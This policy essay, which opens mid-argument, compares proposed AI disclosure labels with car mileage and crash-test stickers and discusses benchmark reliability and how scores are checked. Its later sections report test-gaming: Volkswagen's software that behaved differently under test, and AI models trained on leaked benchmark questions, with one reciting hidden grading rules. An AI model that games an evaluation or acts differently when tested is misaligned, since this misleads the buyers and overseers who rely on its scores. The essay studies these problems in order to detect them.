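Most of the criticism concerns training data. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) quotes Don Beyer, the lead sponsor, as saying companies should not have to give away "their secret sauce". Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, replied that the bill seemed aimed more at creating opportunities to sue AI companies than at transparency. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology saw the bill as a way to clarify and standardise what large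 developers already publish.

Levine's concern is reasonable for training data but applies much less to a version number or an error rate. The problem is that the bill combines information meant for different readers. Representative Sara Jacobs's office promotes it both as consumer protection and as a way for artists to learn what went into the models. A novelist needs a searchable list of books, which would be useless to a clinic choosing an AI medical assistant.

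Another Senate bill, the CLEAR Act, addresses the artists' problem separately. According to PYMNTS's *Senators Introduce Bill to Require Disclosure of AI* (2026), developers would notify the Register of Copyrights of the copyrighted works they used, and the Register would keep a public database. That database is a better place for the information than a label. Moving the training data disclosures there would remove the most disputed contents of H.R. 8094, which most buyers would not use.

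Alston & Bird, a law firm, considers H.R. 8094 unlikely to pass unchanged. In September 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced a rival bill, which Targeted News Service identifies as the AI Systems Transparency Act. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the bill would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

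The four senators had already set out their aims in a letter to AI companies, which Senator Katie Britt's office published in December 2025. They wanted disclosures to help consumers, families, teachers and policymakers decide how to use AI, and to let outside evaluators assess a model's risks. One document can hardly serve both purposes. A parent may want to know whether a chatbot discourages self-harm, while an evaluator needs the full test setup to repeat the measurement. The car sticker deals with this by giving the buyer star ratings and a reference to further information.

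A third federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would change less. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules for frontier models closely followed the three state laws. If Congress enacted it in that form, federal law would require developers to report on catastrophic risk, but buyers would still have no test results they could use to compare systems.

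### The European form and the American health rule

The European Union's Model Documentation Form looks more like a label, although the public never sees it. The form is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has fields for the model's name, release date, inputs and outputs, licence, intended uses, training data, computing and energy use.

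The form also fixes the units for a few entries. Developers report the energy used in training in megawatt-hours and the model's size as a number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. This makes these entries comparable across models, unlike "performance on industry standard benchmarks". But the form standardises facts about how a developer built the model, and it has no measure of how well the model works that is equivalent to a car's mileage figure. Developers of the most powerful models describe their safety tests in a separate report to the EU's AI Office, and they largely choose the test methods themselves.

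The form also has different readers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasted California's public reports with the AI Act, which directs similar disclosures to regulators. Regulators receive the form only on request, and companies that build products on the model receive some of the fields. The general public gets a summary of the training data. The EU's approach suits a business that needs to know which inputs a model accepts, but it doesn't help a school choose between two finished products.

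In the United States, the closest existing requirement to an AI sticker applies to health software. A rule that the federal health department completed in December 2023 requires developers seeking government certification for electronic health-record systems to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, intended patients, uses to avoid, the data behind it and measures of its performance. The software must give hospitals access to plain-language descriptions of the attributes.

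Unlike most AI laws, the rule requires software to indicate when no information is available for some attributes, including performance on data from outside the developer's own sources. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why this matters. Its maker, Epic, had reported accuracy scores between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the tool on patients at the University of Michigan in 2021, it scored 0.63. A hospital that saw only Epic's figures would have expected a much better tool, and a notice that nobody had tested it elsewhere would have been a useful warning.

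Even this rule doesn't specify which performance measure to use or how many patients a test must include. It may also be a short-lived precedent. It took effect for developers in January 2025, and that December the department proposed deleting the source attributes as part of a plan to reduce the burden on health-software companies.

### How close these requirements come to a sticker

| Requirement | Contents | Format | Issuer | Main readers |
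|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car window sticker | Identity, price, fuel economy, crash ratings | One label on the car | Manufacturer | Retail buyers |
| H.R. 8094 (bill) | All four groups, training data, computing | Consumer-friendly web page and machine-readable FTC listing, with a system-card option | Business offering a covered model | Public and FTC |
| State frontier laws | Seven basic items; catastrophic-risk summary and safety framework from large developers | Web pages or a system card | Frontier developer | Public and state officials |
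| EU documentation form | Identity, configuration, intended use, training data, computing, energy | Standard form | Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies building on the model, and regulators on request |
| US health rule | 31 attributes, including purpose, cautions and performance | Plain-language text inside the software | Developer of certified health software | Hospital staff |

The table leaves out the AI Systems Transparency Act, whose sponsors have the same broad readership in mind as H.R. 8094.

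None of these requirements prescribes a test of capability or safety, which is the main difference between them and the mileage figure on a car. Each still supplies something useful for a label. H.R. 8094 has the public website and the best set of identity entries. The European form shows how to specify a unit, and the health rule shows how to handle a missing result. The state laws are the ones most American developers will have to follow, but they contribute the least because their detailed disclosures concern rare disasters and what every developer must publish is minimal.

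A drafter who wanted a true sticker could begin with about ten identity and configuration entries, which are easy to provide and can each be defined in a sentence. Measured results should cover far fewer than the 12 subjects in H.R. 8094. Three or four tests that an agency defined properly would help a buyer more than a dozen that each developer chose for itself. For the remaining subjects, the developer could state whether it had tested the system and link to the details in its system card.

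The drafter should also drop any entry that no evidence could prove false, such as the House bill's "precautions the foundation model takes", which almost any description would satisfy.

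## Producing the numbers: vehicle tests and AI evaluations compared

An agency that defined a few tests for an AI label would have to standardize almost everything about them except the product being tested. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does this for the mileage figure on the window sticker. It specifies the car's speed at every second of the test, the temperature of the room and the fuel.

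### How the EPA method produces a mileage figure

The car is driven in a laboratory, with its drive wheels on rollers whose resistance simulates the car's weight and air drag. A screen shows the driver how fast to go at each moment, and the driver must stay within about 2 miles per hour of that speed. The city test covers 11 miles at an average of 21 miles per hour, with a cold start and many stops. The highway test covers 10 miles at an average of 48 miles per hour and never goes above 60.

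Technicians at the laboratory collect the exhaust, measure the carbon in it, and calculate how many gallons the engine burned. They can do this without measuring the fuel directly because all of that carbon came from the fuel.

Both driving patterns date from the 1970s and are gentler than most modern driving. From 1985 EPA corrected for this by cutting the city result by 10 percent and the highway result by 22 percent. For 2008 models it added three tests: one with hard acceleration and speeds up to 80 miles per hour, one with the air conditioning on at 95°F, and one with a cold start at 20°F. A manufacturer can run all five tests. For many cars it can instead run the original two and estimate the rest with formulas, which for 2008 models were:

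City label mpg = 1 ÷ (0.003259 + 1.1805 ÷ city test mpg)

Highway label mpg = 1 ÷ (0.001376 + 1.3466 ÷ highway test mpg)

EPA has since updated the constants. Suppose a car gets 32 miles per gallon in the city test and 45 in the highway test. The formulas give 25 city and 32 highway for the label. The combined figure, which assumes 55 percent of miles are in the city, is 28. Without the correction it would be 37.

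The federal rules in eCFR's *Labeling requirements* still use the uncorrected figure, a combined value from the two original tests, to determine whether some labels must include a warning that the manufacturer may owe the Gas Guzzler Tax. One car can therefore have two official mileage figures for different purposes.

EPA expected its 2008 method to lower city figures by about 12 percent on average and highway figures by about 8 percent. Zhenhong Lin and David Greene of Oak Ridge National Laboratory compared the old and new figures with mileage that drivers had reported. In 2011 they found that the new figures tended to be too low and that neither set predicted an individual's mileage well. People who record their mileage may drive more carefully than most, so the first finding is less certain than the second.

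Much of the remaining gap comes from differences between drivers. EPA's sample label for 2008 gave 18 miles per gallon in the city, with an expected range of 15 to 21 for most drivers. Laboratory error is much smaller. Repeat tests of one car in the same laboratory usually agree to within a percent or two, or about half a mile per gallon for a car rated at 28.

### How NHTSA turns a crash into stars

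For the frontal rating, NHTSA runs the car into a rigid wall at 35 miles per hour. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat, and one the size of a small woman sits beside it. In one side test, a 3,015-pound barrier hits the stationary car at 38.5 miles per hour. In another, the car slides sideways into a pole at 20 miles per hour. The rollover rating depends mainly on how far apart the wheels are and how high the car's centre of gravity is.

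Sensors in the frontal dummies record what happens to the head, neck, chest and thighs. NHTSA converts each reading into a probability of injury, then combines the four:

P = 1 − (1 − head) × (1 − neck) × (1 − chest) × (1 − thigh)

If the four risks are 2, 4, 3 and 1 percent, the combined risk is 9.7 percent. On the scale NHTSA introduced for 2011 models, a combined risk below about 10 percent earns five stars, and one from about 10 to 15 percent earns four. If the neck risk were 5 percent instead of 4, the combined risk would be 10.6 percent and the dummy's result would drop to four stars.

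Such small differences matter because NHTSA normally crashes only one car in each test. In the early 1980s it crashed a dozen Chevrolet Citations in the same way at three laboratories, and the head injury readings varied considerably. This variation doesn't show in the star rating of a car in the middle of a band, but it can move a car near the edge up or down a whole star.

The ratings are somewhat related to outcomes in real crashes. In 1994 Charles Kahane of NHTSA studied head-on collisions between cars of similar weight and found that belted drivers of cars with good test scores were about 20 to 25 percent less likely to die than those in cars with poor scores. But the frontal test crashes a vehicle into a rigid wall, which is like hitting a car of the same weight. NHTSA therefore warns buyers not to compare the frontal ratings of vehicles that differ by more than 250 pounds. If a small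 five-star car and a large four-star car collide, the small car may protect its driver less well.

### How testers arrive at an AI score

To measure how often an AI assistant answers medical questions correctly, a tester might collect 500 questions, choose a test setup, put each question to the assistant and grade the answers. If 450 are correct, the score is 90 percent.

The 500 questions are a sample of the many thousands that the tester could have asked, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The usual 95 percent margin of error is:

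1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 500) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

The assistant's true rate is therefore probably between 87.4 and 92.6 percent. A rival that scored 92 percent has a range of 89.6 to 94.4. The two-point gap between them has a margin of about 3.5 points, so the tester can't tell from the scores alone which assistant is better. The tester would need about 1,600 questions to bring that margin below two points.

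A tester who has the individual answers can sometimes better judge whether luck explains the gap, because both assistants took the same test. If they differed on only ten questions and the rival was right on all ten, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If they differed on 50 and the rival won by 30 to 20, luck would be quite likely. Both cases give totals of 450 and 460, so a buyer who sees only the totals can't tell which one occurred.

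Small benchmarks have much larger margins of error, especially when their developers divide them into subjects. *BrainBench* (2026) has 100 commonsense questions in categories of five, so a single answer changes a category score by 20 points. *BrainBench* acknowledges that five questions are too few for detailed statistical tests. All eight models got three of the questions wrong and ten right in every run, so those 13 questions did not separate the models.

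The formula also assumes that the questions are a random sample of what people will ask. Few benchmarks meet that condition, because researchers usually write or select questions for their difficulty. The margin is therefore a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

### Random output and consistency

An AI model usually generates each word partly at random, so it can sometimes answer a question wrongly even if it has answered the same question correctly before. If an assistant has a 97 percent chance of answering a question correctly and each try is independent, the chance of eight correct answers in a row is 0.97^8, or about 78 percent. A clinic that asked eight such questions a day would get at least one wrong answer on about one day in five.

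Repeated attempts at a question are often not independent, because a system tends to fail the same questions again. Two assistants could each score 97 percent on 100 questions, one because it always fails the same three and the other because it has a 3 percent chance of failing any question on each attempt. If a tester asks every question eight times, the first assistant will answer 97 of them correctly every time and the second only about 78. The usual score is the same for both, although the first would be much easier to work with, since its users could learn what to avoid.

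Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency directly in *Humanity's First Exam*, using a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100 percent on a measure that gives credit for one success in several tries. The five averaged 85.8 percent when Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and across the related versions.

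*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, had the best consistency score, 92.4 percent. Other models scored much lower, including one at 18.6 percent, although every model compared scored at least 98.5 percent on the lenient measure. A developer that reported only the lenient score could make almost any of them look perfect.

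The researchers' choice of questions makes the results look worse than they would in everyday use. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in four tries. This favours questions that models answer inconsistently, so it probably widens the gap between the single-try and consistency scores. Pictures accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. A homework helper that reads photographs of worksheets would probably be less reliable than its overall score suggests, and a text-only one more reliable.

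An AI system's score may vary more between two runs than between two gradings of the same run. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026), AI judges scored records of AI agents' work on ten dimensions. On one dimension, two gradings of the same record differed by 0.04 on average, while two runs of the same agent differed by 0.12. On another, the gradings differed by 0.13 and the runs by 0.11, so inconsistent grading could explain the whole difference between runs. A tester who repeats only the run or only the grading won't know which is causing the variation.

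### Wording and grading

Rewording a question can change a model's score by more than the margin of error. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the wording of questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points across six models, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. The paper attributes much of the fall to models having seen the original questions in training.

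Rewording a prompt can change how models rank as well as their scores. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how original models are when they invent alien creatures, warns against directly comparing scores or rankings from different prompt wordings. An agency could prescribe one wording, as EPA prescribes one driving pattern, but customers phrase their questions in many ways. Requiring the same set of several wordings for every model would make the results more realistic and keep them comparable.

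Grading is simplest when each question has one correct answer, but the answer key can be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert knowledge, cites a July 2025 finding that about 30 percent of its chemistry and biology answers are probably incorrect. If so, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 70 percent in those subjects.

Longer answers need a judge, and testers now often use another AI model because human graders are slow and expensive. The evidence suggests that AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of how robots behave around people, the AI judge agreed with the majority of three human graders on about 90 percent of the items sampled, roughly as often as the graders agreed among themselves.

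But sometimes people agree very little. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images, and any two of them gave exactly the same grade only 58 percent of the time. The AI judge's agreement with each person was within the range of agreement between the people. The graders needed clearer criteria, and replacing the AI judge with a fifth person would not have made the grades more reliable.

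An AI judge that is usually consistent can also give widely different scores to the same work. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI examiner graded 50 transcripts of students' oral exams five times each. The five scores typically differed by a single point, but for six transcripts they differed by 6 to 12 points.

Better instructions for an AI judge may not help. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tested many versions of instructions for AI markers. Adding a warning about bias to one detailed version reduced the average error from 10.78 to 10.46 marks in one set of results but raised it from 10.07 to 11.40 in another. An agency that relied on an AI judge would therefore have to keep both the judge's version and its instructions unchanged, and would need a plan for when the developer withdrew that version.

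### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

The test setup can matter more than all of these. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple on-screen games without instructions. A system has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it in as few moves as possible. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, uses the same standard setup for every developer's model. In this setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself from one move to the next. The foundation also reports results with a "provider adapter", which lets the model keep its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

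In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but it used the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup. Other leading models show similar gaps. The table combines Faisal's figures with ARC Prize's published results.

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
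| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave a slightly lower standard score for Claude Fable 5.2, 79 percent, which would still put it first in that column. With the adapter, both OpenAI models score higher than Claude Fable 5.2. The biggest danger for a buyer is comparing scores across columns. If Google printed 97.5 percent and Anthropic printed 81.2 percent, Gemini 4 Argon would look far better than Claude Fable 5.2, although Gemini scored lower in both setups.

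OpenAI had explained the cause in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the official setup, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and its record of the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Turning on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize later found an even larger gap, in percentage points, in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

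The computing budget also affects the score, though how much depends on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the score ranged from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort, and the model did better with no reasoning (35.2 percent) than at low effort. More effort per move did not always make the test more expensive. The run at maximum effort cost $26,098, while the one at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6 percent. With the adapter, the model scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every level.

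According to ARC Prize, the standard setup compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. When OpenAI published its July result, ARC Prize defended its standard approach as the fair way to compare models, The Decoder reported.

For a consumer label, the adapter result is usually more relevant, provided that customers get the same features. EPA's method fixes the route and the temperature but lets each car use its own gearbox. Similarly, an AI test could fix the tasks, the number of tries and the grading, and let each system manage its memory as it does for customers.

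The tools a model can use in a test should also match those in the product on sale. In a third setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built map-solving software for one of the games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no such help. Such results belong on a product's label only if the product can also run programs.

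A score also spreads more easily than the description of its setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes the 99.9 percent in its opening paragraph. ARC Prize published both figures on the same day, but readers who wanted the 62.7 percent had to find it there or in coverage such as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to print the score and the name of the setup together.

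### Whether the test measures what the buyer wants

A perfectly repeatable test is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. A test's *validity* is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. Fuel economy has an unusual advantage because miles per gallon measures something the buyer pays for. A person who drives 15,000 miles a year needs 600 gallons at 25 miles per gallon and about 536 at 28. The label may be wrong for that driver, but the driver can easily notice the error at the pump because it is in gallons.

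A benchmark, by contrast, is a proxy for the task a buyer cares about. A school might hope that an assistant that solves puzzles on a screen will also explain fractions well, but it may not. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* tested six leading models on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Claude Fable 5, then among the strongest models on reasoning and coding leaderboards, solved 3 of the 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. No one could have predicted that result from a coding score, though newer models may do better.

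ARC-AGI-3 scores compare the number of actions a system took with a human baseline, so a score of 70 percent doesn't mean that the system won 70 percent of the games. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public set.

Researchers can partly check a test's validity before they publish it. The *LUDIUS* team tested whether its robots were following the household rules they had been given or relying on ordinary manners. When the team reversed the rules, 56 of the 57 cases that had passed before still passed, which is good evidence that the test measures the ability to follow stated rules.

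Researchers can ask experts about less precise qualities. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which covers effects on learning and wellbeing among other things, had 19 outside experts assess whether 18 of its measures were relevant and whether sample conversations tested them. Where several experts rated the same conversations, they agreed least about "scaffolded learning". This concerns whether the system supports a learner's own progress, which is probably what a school would most want to know about a homework helper.

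The strongest check is to compare test results with what happens in use, as Kahane did for crash scores and the Michigan researchers did for Epic's sepsis tool. Most AI benchmarks have no such comparison. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Until a benchmark has been checked this way, a label should report the test result ("answered 900 of 1,000 nursing questions correctly") rather than the ability the test is meant to measure ("90 percent medical ability").

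### Scales that wear out

A rating scale can become less useful even if every measurement is accurate. As cars improved, crash-test ratings clustered at the top of the scale. By the late 2000s nearly all new models earned four or five stars in the frontal test, so buyers could learn little from the rating about how the models differed. NHTSA made the tests and the scale stricter for 2011 models, but within a few years most cars again had four or five stars.

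EPA adjusts the scale for the sticker's 1-to-10 fuel-economy score as the market changes, which keeps vehicles from bunching at a few scores. As a result, the same mileage gets different scores in different years. ForCar's *25 MPG Scored 6.4 Out of 10 in 2012*, an analysis of EPA data by a company that sells vehicle-history checks, found that vehicles rated at 25 miles per gallon averaged 6.43 in 2010–14 and 5.09 from 2025 onward. The first period includes years before the score appeared on the sticker, so the size of the fall is approximate.

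The score could therefore badly mislead someone comparing a 2012 car with a 2026 one, but the miles per gallon printed beside it would not. The federal labelling rules also require the manufacturer to print the current range of fuel economy among comparable cars, so the buyer can see how the car compares with them without a change of unit.

AI benchmarks have fixed scales, like crash-test stars, but AI systems approach the top of the scale much faster than cars do. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) notes that models now exceed 90 percent on MMLU, which limits what that test can reveal about the best ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records a top score of 24 percent in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition in 2025. A year later, the top score was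 91.25 percent.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent in spring 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 percent with the adapter. Part of that rise came from the change in setup, but the best score in the standard setup also rose, to 62.7 percent in September and about 80 percent in November. A law that named ARC-AGI-3 in May would have required a test that almost every system failed, and by November several leading systems would have been practically tied on it.

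Crash-test programs responded by making their tests harder, and ARC Prize plans to do the same with a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027. Results from each new test cannot be compared directly with earlier ones. An agency could run several older systems on both the old and the new test to show roughly what an old score would be on the new scale.

Saturation is a smaller problem for a safety label than for a ranking of the most capable models. If every assistant on sale answered 99.9 percent of questions about drug doses correctly, the test would no longer help a hospital choose among them, but it would still show that a new assistant that scored 95 percent was dangerous. The label could state these results as failures, because the difference between 1 and 50 failures in 1,000 is easier to see than the difference between 99.9 and 95 percent.

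### Which AI quantities could have a standard test now

A quantity is ready for a standard test if people agree on what counts as success, repeat tests give similar results, and the result relates closely to what a buyer wants. By those criteria, some AI quantities are about as ready as fuel economy was in the 1970s, and others are much less ready.

| Quantity | Ready now? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
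| Time and cost to complete a fixed set of tasks | Yes | Prices and server speeds change |
| Wrong answers to factual questions with checked answers | Yes, with about 1,600 questions in several wordings | Errors in the answer key, and the need for new questions |
| Consistency on easy tasks | Yes | Choosing tasks that resemble everyday use |
| Refusal of specified dangerous requests | Partly | Disagreement over partial refusals |
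| Long tasks with tools | Partly | Results depend heavily on the setup and are expensive to repeat |
| Effects on learning or wellbeing | No | Experts disagree about what to count |
| Overall intelligence or risk of catastrophe | No | No agreed unit, and no single task that represents it |

Time and cost are the measures most like miles per gallon, because the customer bears both directly. They don't measure the quality of the work, so a label would have to pair them with an error rate from the same tasks.

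Consistency is probably the most valuable addition, because it matters to anyone who uses a system repeatedly and developers rarely report it. The test questions can be short, with answers that a computer can check. Kelly and colleagues have shown that models that look identical on a lenient measure can differ in consistency. But an agency would need to draw its questions from ordinary use rather than from a collection of known failures.

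Repeated runs are much harder to afford for long tasks. ARC Prize spent $26,098 running ARC-AGI-3 on GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting, so eight runs would cost about $209,000. A large developer could pay that for each major release, but the tutoring company that builds on its model could not. For these tasks, a label might have to report the result of a single run, as NHTSA does with a single crash, and include a note that the test was run only once.

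The case for a number is weakest for catastrophic risk, although the state laws require the most on that subject. A test can show whether a system helped with a particular step in making a weapon. Combining several such results into a score out of ten would require judgements about attackers, defences and luck that no laboratory can measure. By contrast, NHTSA can turn a dummy's readings into a probability of injury because researchers have decades of data on how bodies respond to impact.

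## Checking that the numbers are true

A prescribed test makes honest results comparable, but a company can still run the test badly or report only its best results. The main safeguard for the mileage figure is that someone else can repeat the measurement, because EPA publishes the method and anyone can buy the car.

### How EPA checks a mileage figure

Manufacturers test their own cars and send the results to EPA. The agency confirms about 15 percent of them, according to its *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*. *How Vehicles Are Tested*, on the government's consumer site, gives the share as 15 to 20 percent.

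eCFR's *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator* lets EPA order a manufacturer to hand over a test car. If EPA's result agrees with the manufacturer's, EPA's figure becomes the official one. If the two differ, EPA repeats the test, up to four tests in total, and rejects the car's data if the results still don't agree. If a company's results generally differ too much from EPA's, the agency can reject all of the company's fuel-economy data until the company finds the cause.

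Manufacturers must also repeat some tests themselves, for example when the same type of car has previously failed an emissions standard. If the first test gives 32 miles per gallon and the second gives 31, the difference is just over the 3 percent limit, so the company must either test again or accept the lower figure.

### Hyundai and Kia

These checks exposed the errors at Hyundai and Kia. Owners had complained about their mileage, and when EPA tested a 2012 Hyundai Elantra, its results didn't match the company's. The agency then examined other models. Autoblog's *Hyundai, Kia admit exaggerated mileage claims, will compensate owners* (2012) reprints the announcements of November 2, 2012, in which the companies lowered the ratings of about 900,000 cars. The ratings fell by about 1 mile per gallon for 580,000 cars, by 2 for 240,000, and by 3 or 4 for 80,000. The average for the companies'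 2012 models fell only from 27 to 26, a difference that an owner could easily have blamed on traffic or the weather.

The fault lay in a measurement that the companies made before the laboratory test. They let a car coast in neutral on a track and recorded how quickly it slowed, to set the resistance of the laboratory's rollers. EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) describes how they got resistance figures that were too low. They tested at temperatures at which the cars coasted farther, and in some cases relied mostly on runs with a tailwind. They also chose favourable results from many runs instead of averaging them. The companies called these honest mistakes.

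EPA found the error by doing its own coasting tests on production cars. A laboratory that set its rollers with the companies' figures would have reproduced it. Similarly, an AI auditor who reruns a developer's test with the developer's questions and grading program will confirm the arithmetic, but will not learn whether the questions or the grading were sound.

Hyundai and Kia paid owners for the extra fuel plus 15 percent, or about $88 for someone who had driven 15,000 miles in a car whose rating fell by 1 mile per gallon. They also agreed to pay up to $395 million to settle dozens of class actions, according to Automotive News' *Hyundai, Kia agree to $350M U.S. settlement over inflated mileage claims* (2014). The federal case ended in November 2014 with a $100 million civil penalty and the loss of emission credits worth over $200 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United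 States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia*. That case concerned greenhouse-gas emissions, which the companies had understated along with fuel use, and covered about 1.18 million vehicles.

Before this case, EPA had made manufacturers correct a label only twice since 2000. That low number now looks more likely to be the result of missed errors than of accurate labels. EPA tightened its checks across the industry, and in 2014 Ford lowered the ratings of six models because of an error in the same kind of measurement.

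### Volkswagen

The Volkswagen case shows how a manufacturer can defeat a test whose details it knows, though it concerned pollution limits rather than the mileage figure. From the 2009 model year, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls only then. The software monitored the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure, inputs that "precisely track" the federal test procedure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number sold in the United States at about 590,000.

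Routine checks missed Volkswagen's defeat devices for years. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, reports that neither Volkswagen's required tests of cars already on the road nor EPA's own, a few dozen a year, had indicated a problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring emissions on the road, for a study commissioned by the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation. Volkswagen first blamed a software fault. It admitted in September 2015 that the cars had defeat devices, after federal and state regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In 2017 it agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

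More of the usual government testing would probably not have helped. European regulators relied more heavily on testing before sale, and they missed the software too. The university researchers succeeded because they tested the cars in conditions that the software did not treat as a test, and they didn't need Volkswagen's permission. EPA has since started screening for such software.

### What an outside checker of an AI score needs

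| Requirement | Car mileage | AI score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact product | The checker can buy the car | The developer must keep the dated version available and disclose which model answered |
| The test setup | EPA publishes it | The developer must supply the prompts, tools, number of tries and grading rules |
| A test the maker can't prepare for | EPA can choose the car and measure the inputs itself | The checker needs questions that the model has never seen |
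| Money | One car and some laboratory time | Sometimes a large computing budget |
| Permission | EPA can demand the car, and others can buy one | The developer controls access and can close an account |

Several of these were missing when outsiders tried to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's filters screened every prompt, and any prompt flagged for a subject such as biology or cybersecurity was either refused or sent to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in some of the tests, evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI recorded a score of 93 percent when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, and 56 percent when refusals counted as failures. Neither figure measures Fable's knowledge alone, though the second is closer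 to what a customer without the fallback to Opus would get.

The developer's description of the setup can also be wrong. Anthropic corrected one test setting in its *System Card* (2026) for the same release two days after publishing it. The model had done best on a simulated business task at "high" effort, not at "max" effort as first stated. Anyone who tried to reproduce the result before the correction would have used the wrong setting.

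### Test questions in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for memorised test questions in four openly released base models, the unfinished models that developers build assistants from. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out more questions from the same test, with the correct answers, that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of the original questions.

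That model reproduced 96 percent of a programming test and 85 percent of a set of science questions. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
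| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. It may also miss some leaks, since a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it.

Finished systems show signs of the same problem. One task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark requires a harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't give the vocal ranges, which appear only in the hidden grading rules. When asked to list its instructions, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges. On 9 of 63 tasks, its output while solving the task normally included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A model could infer some of these rules from general knowledge, so this is weaker evidence than a recited question.

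Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI system was trained on the test questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect this contamination. Shen and colleagues suggest letting outsiders ask whether a given test question is in the training data, but someone with access to that data would still have to verify the answers.

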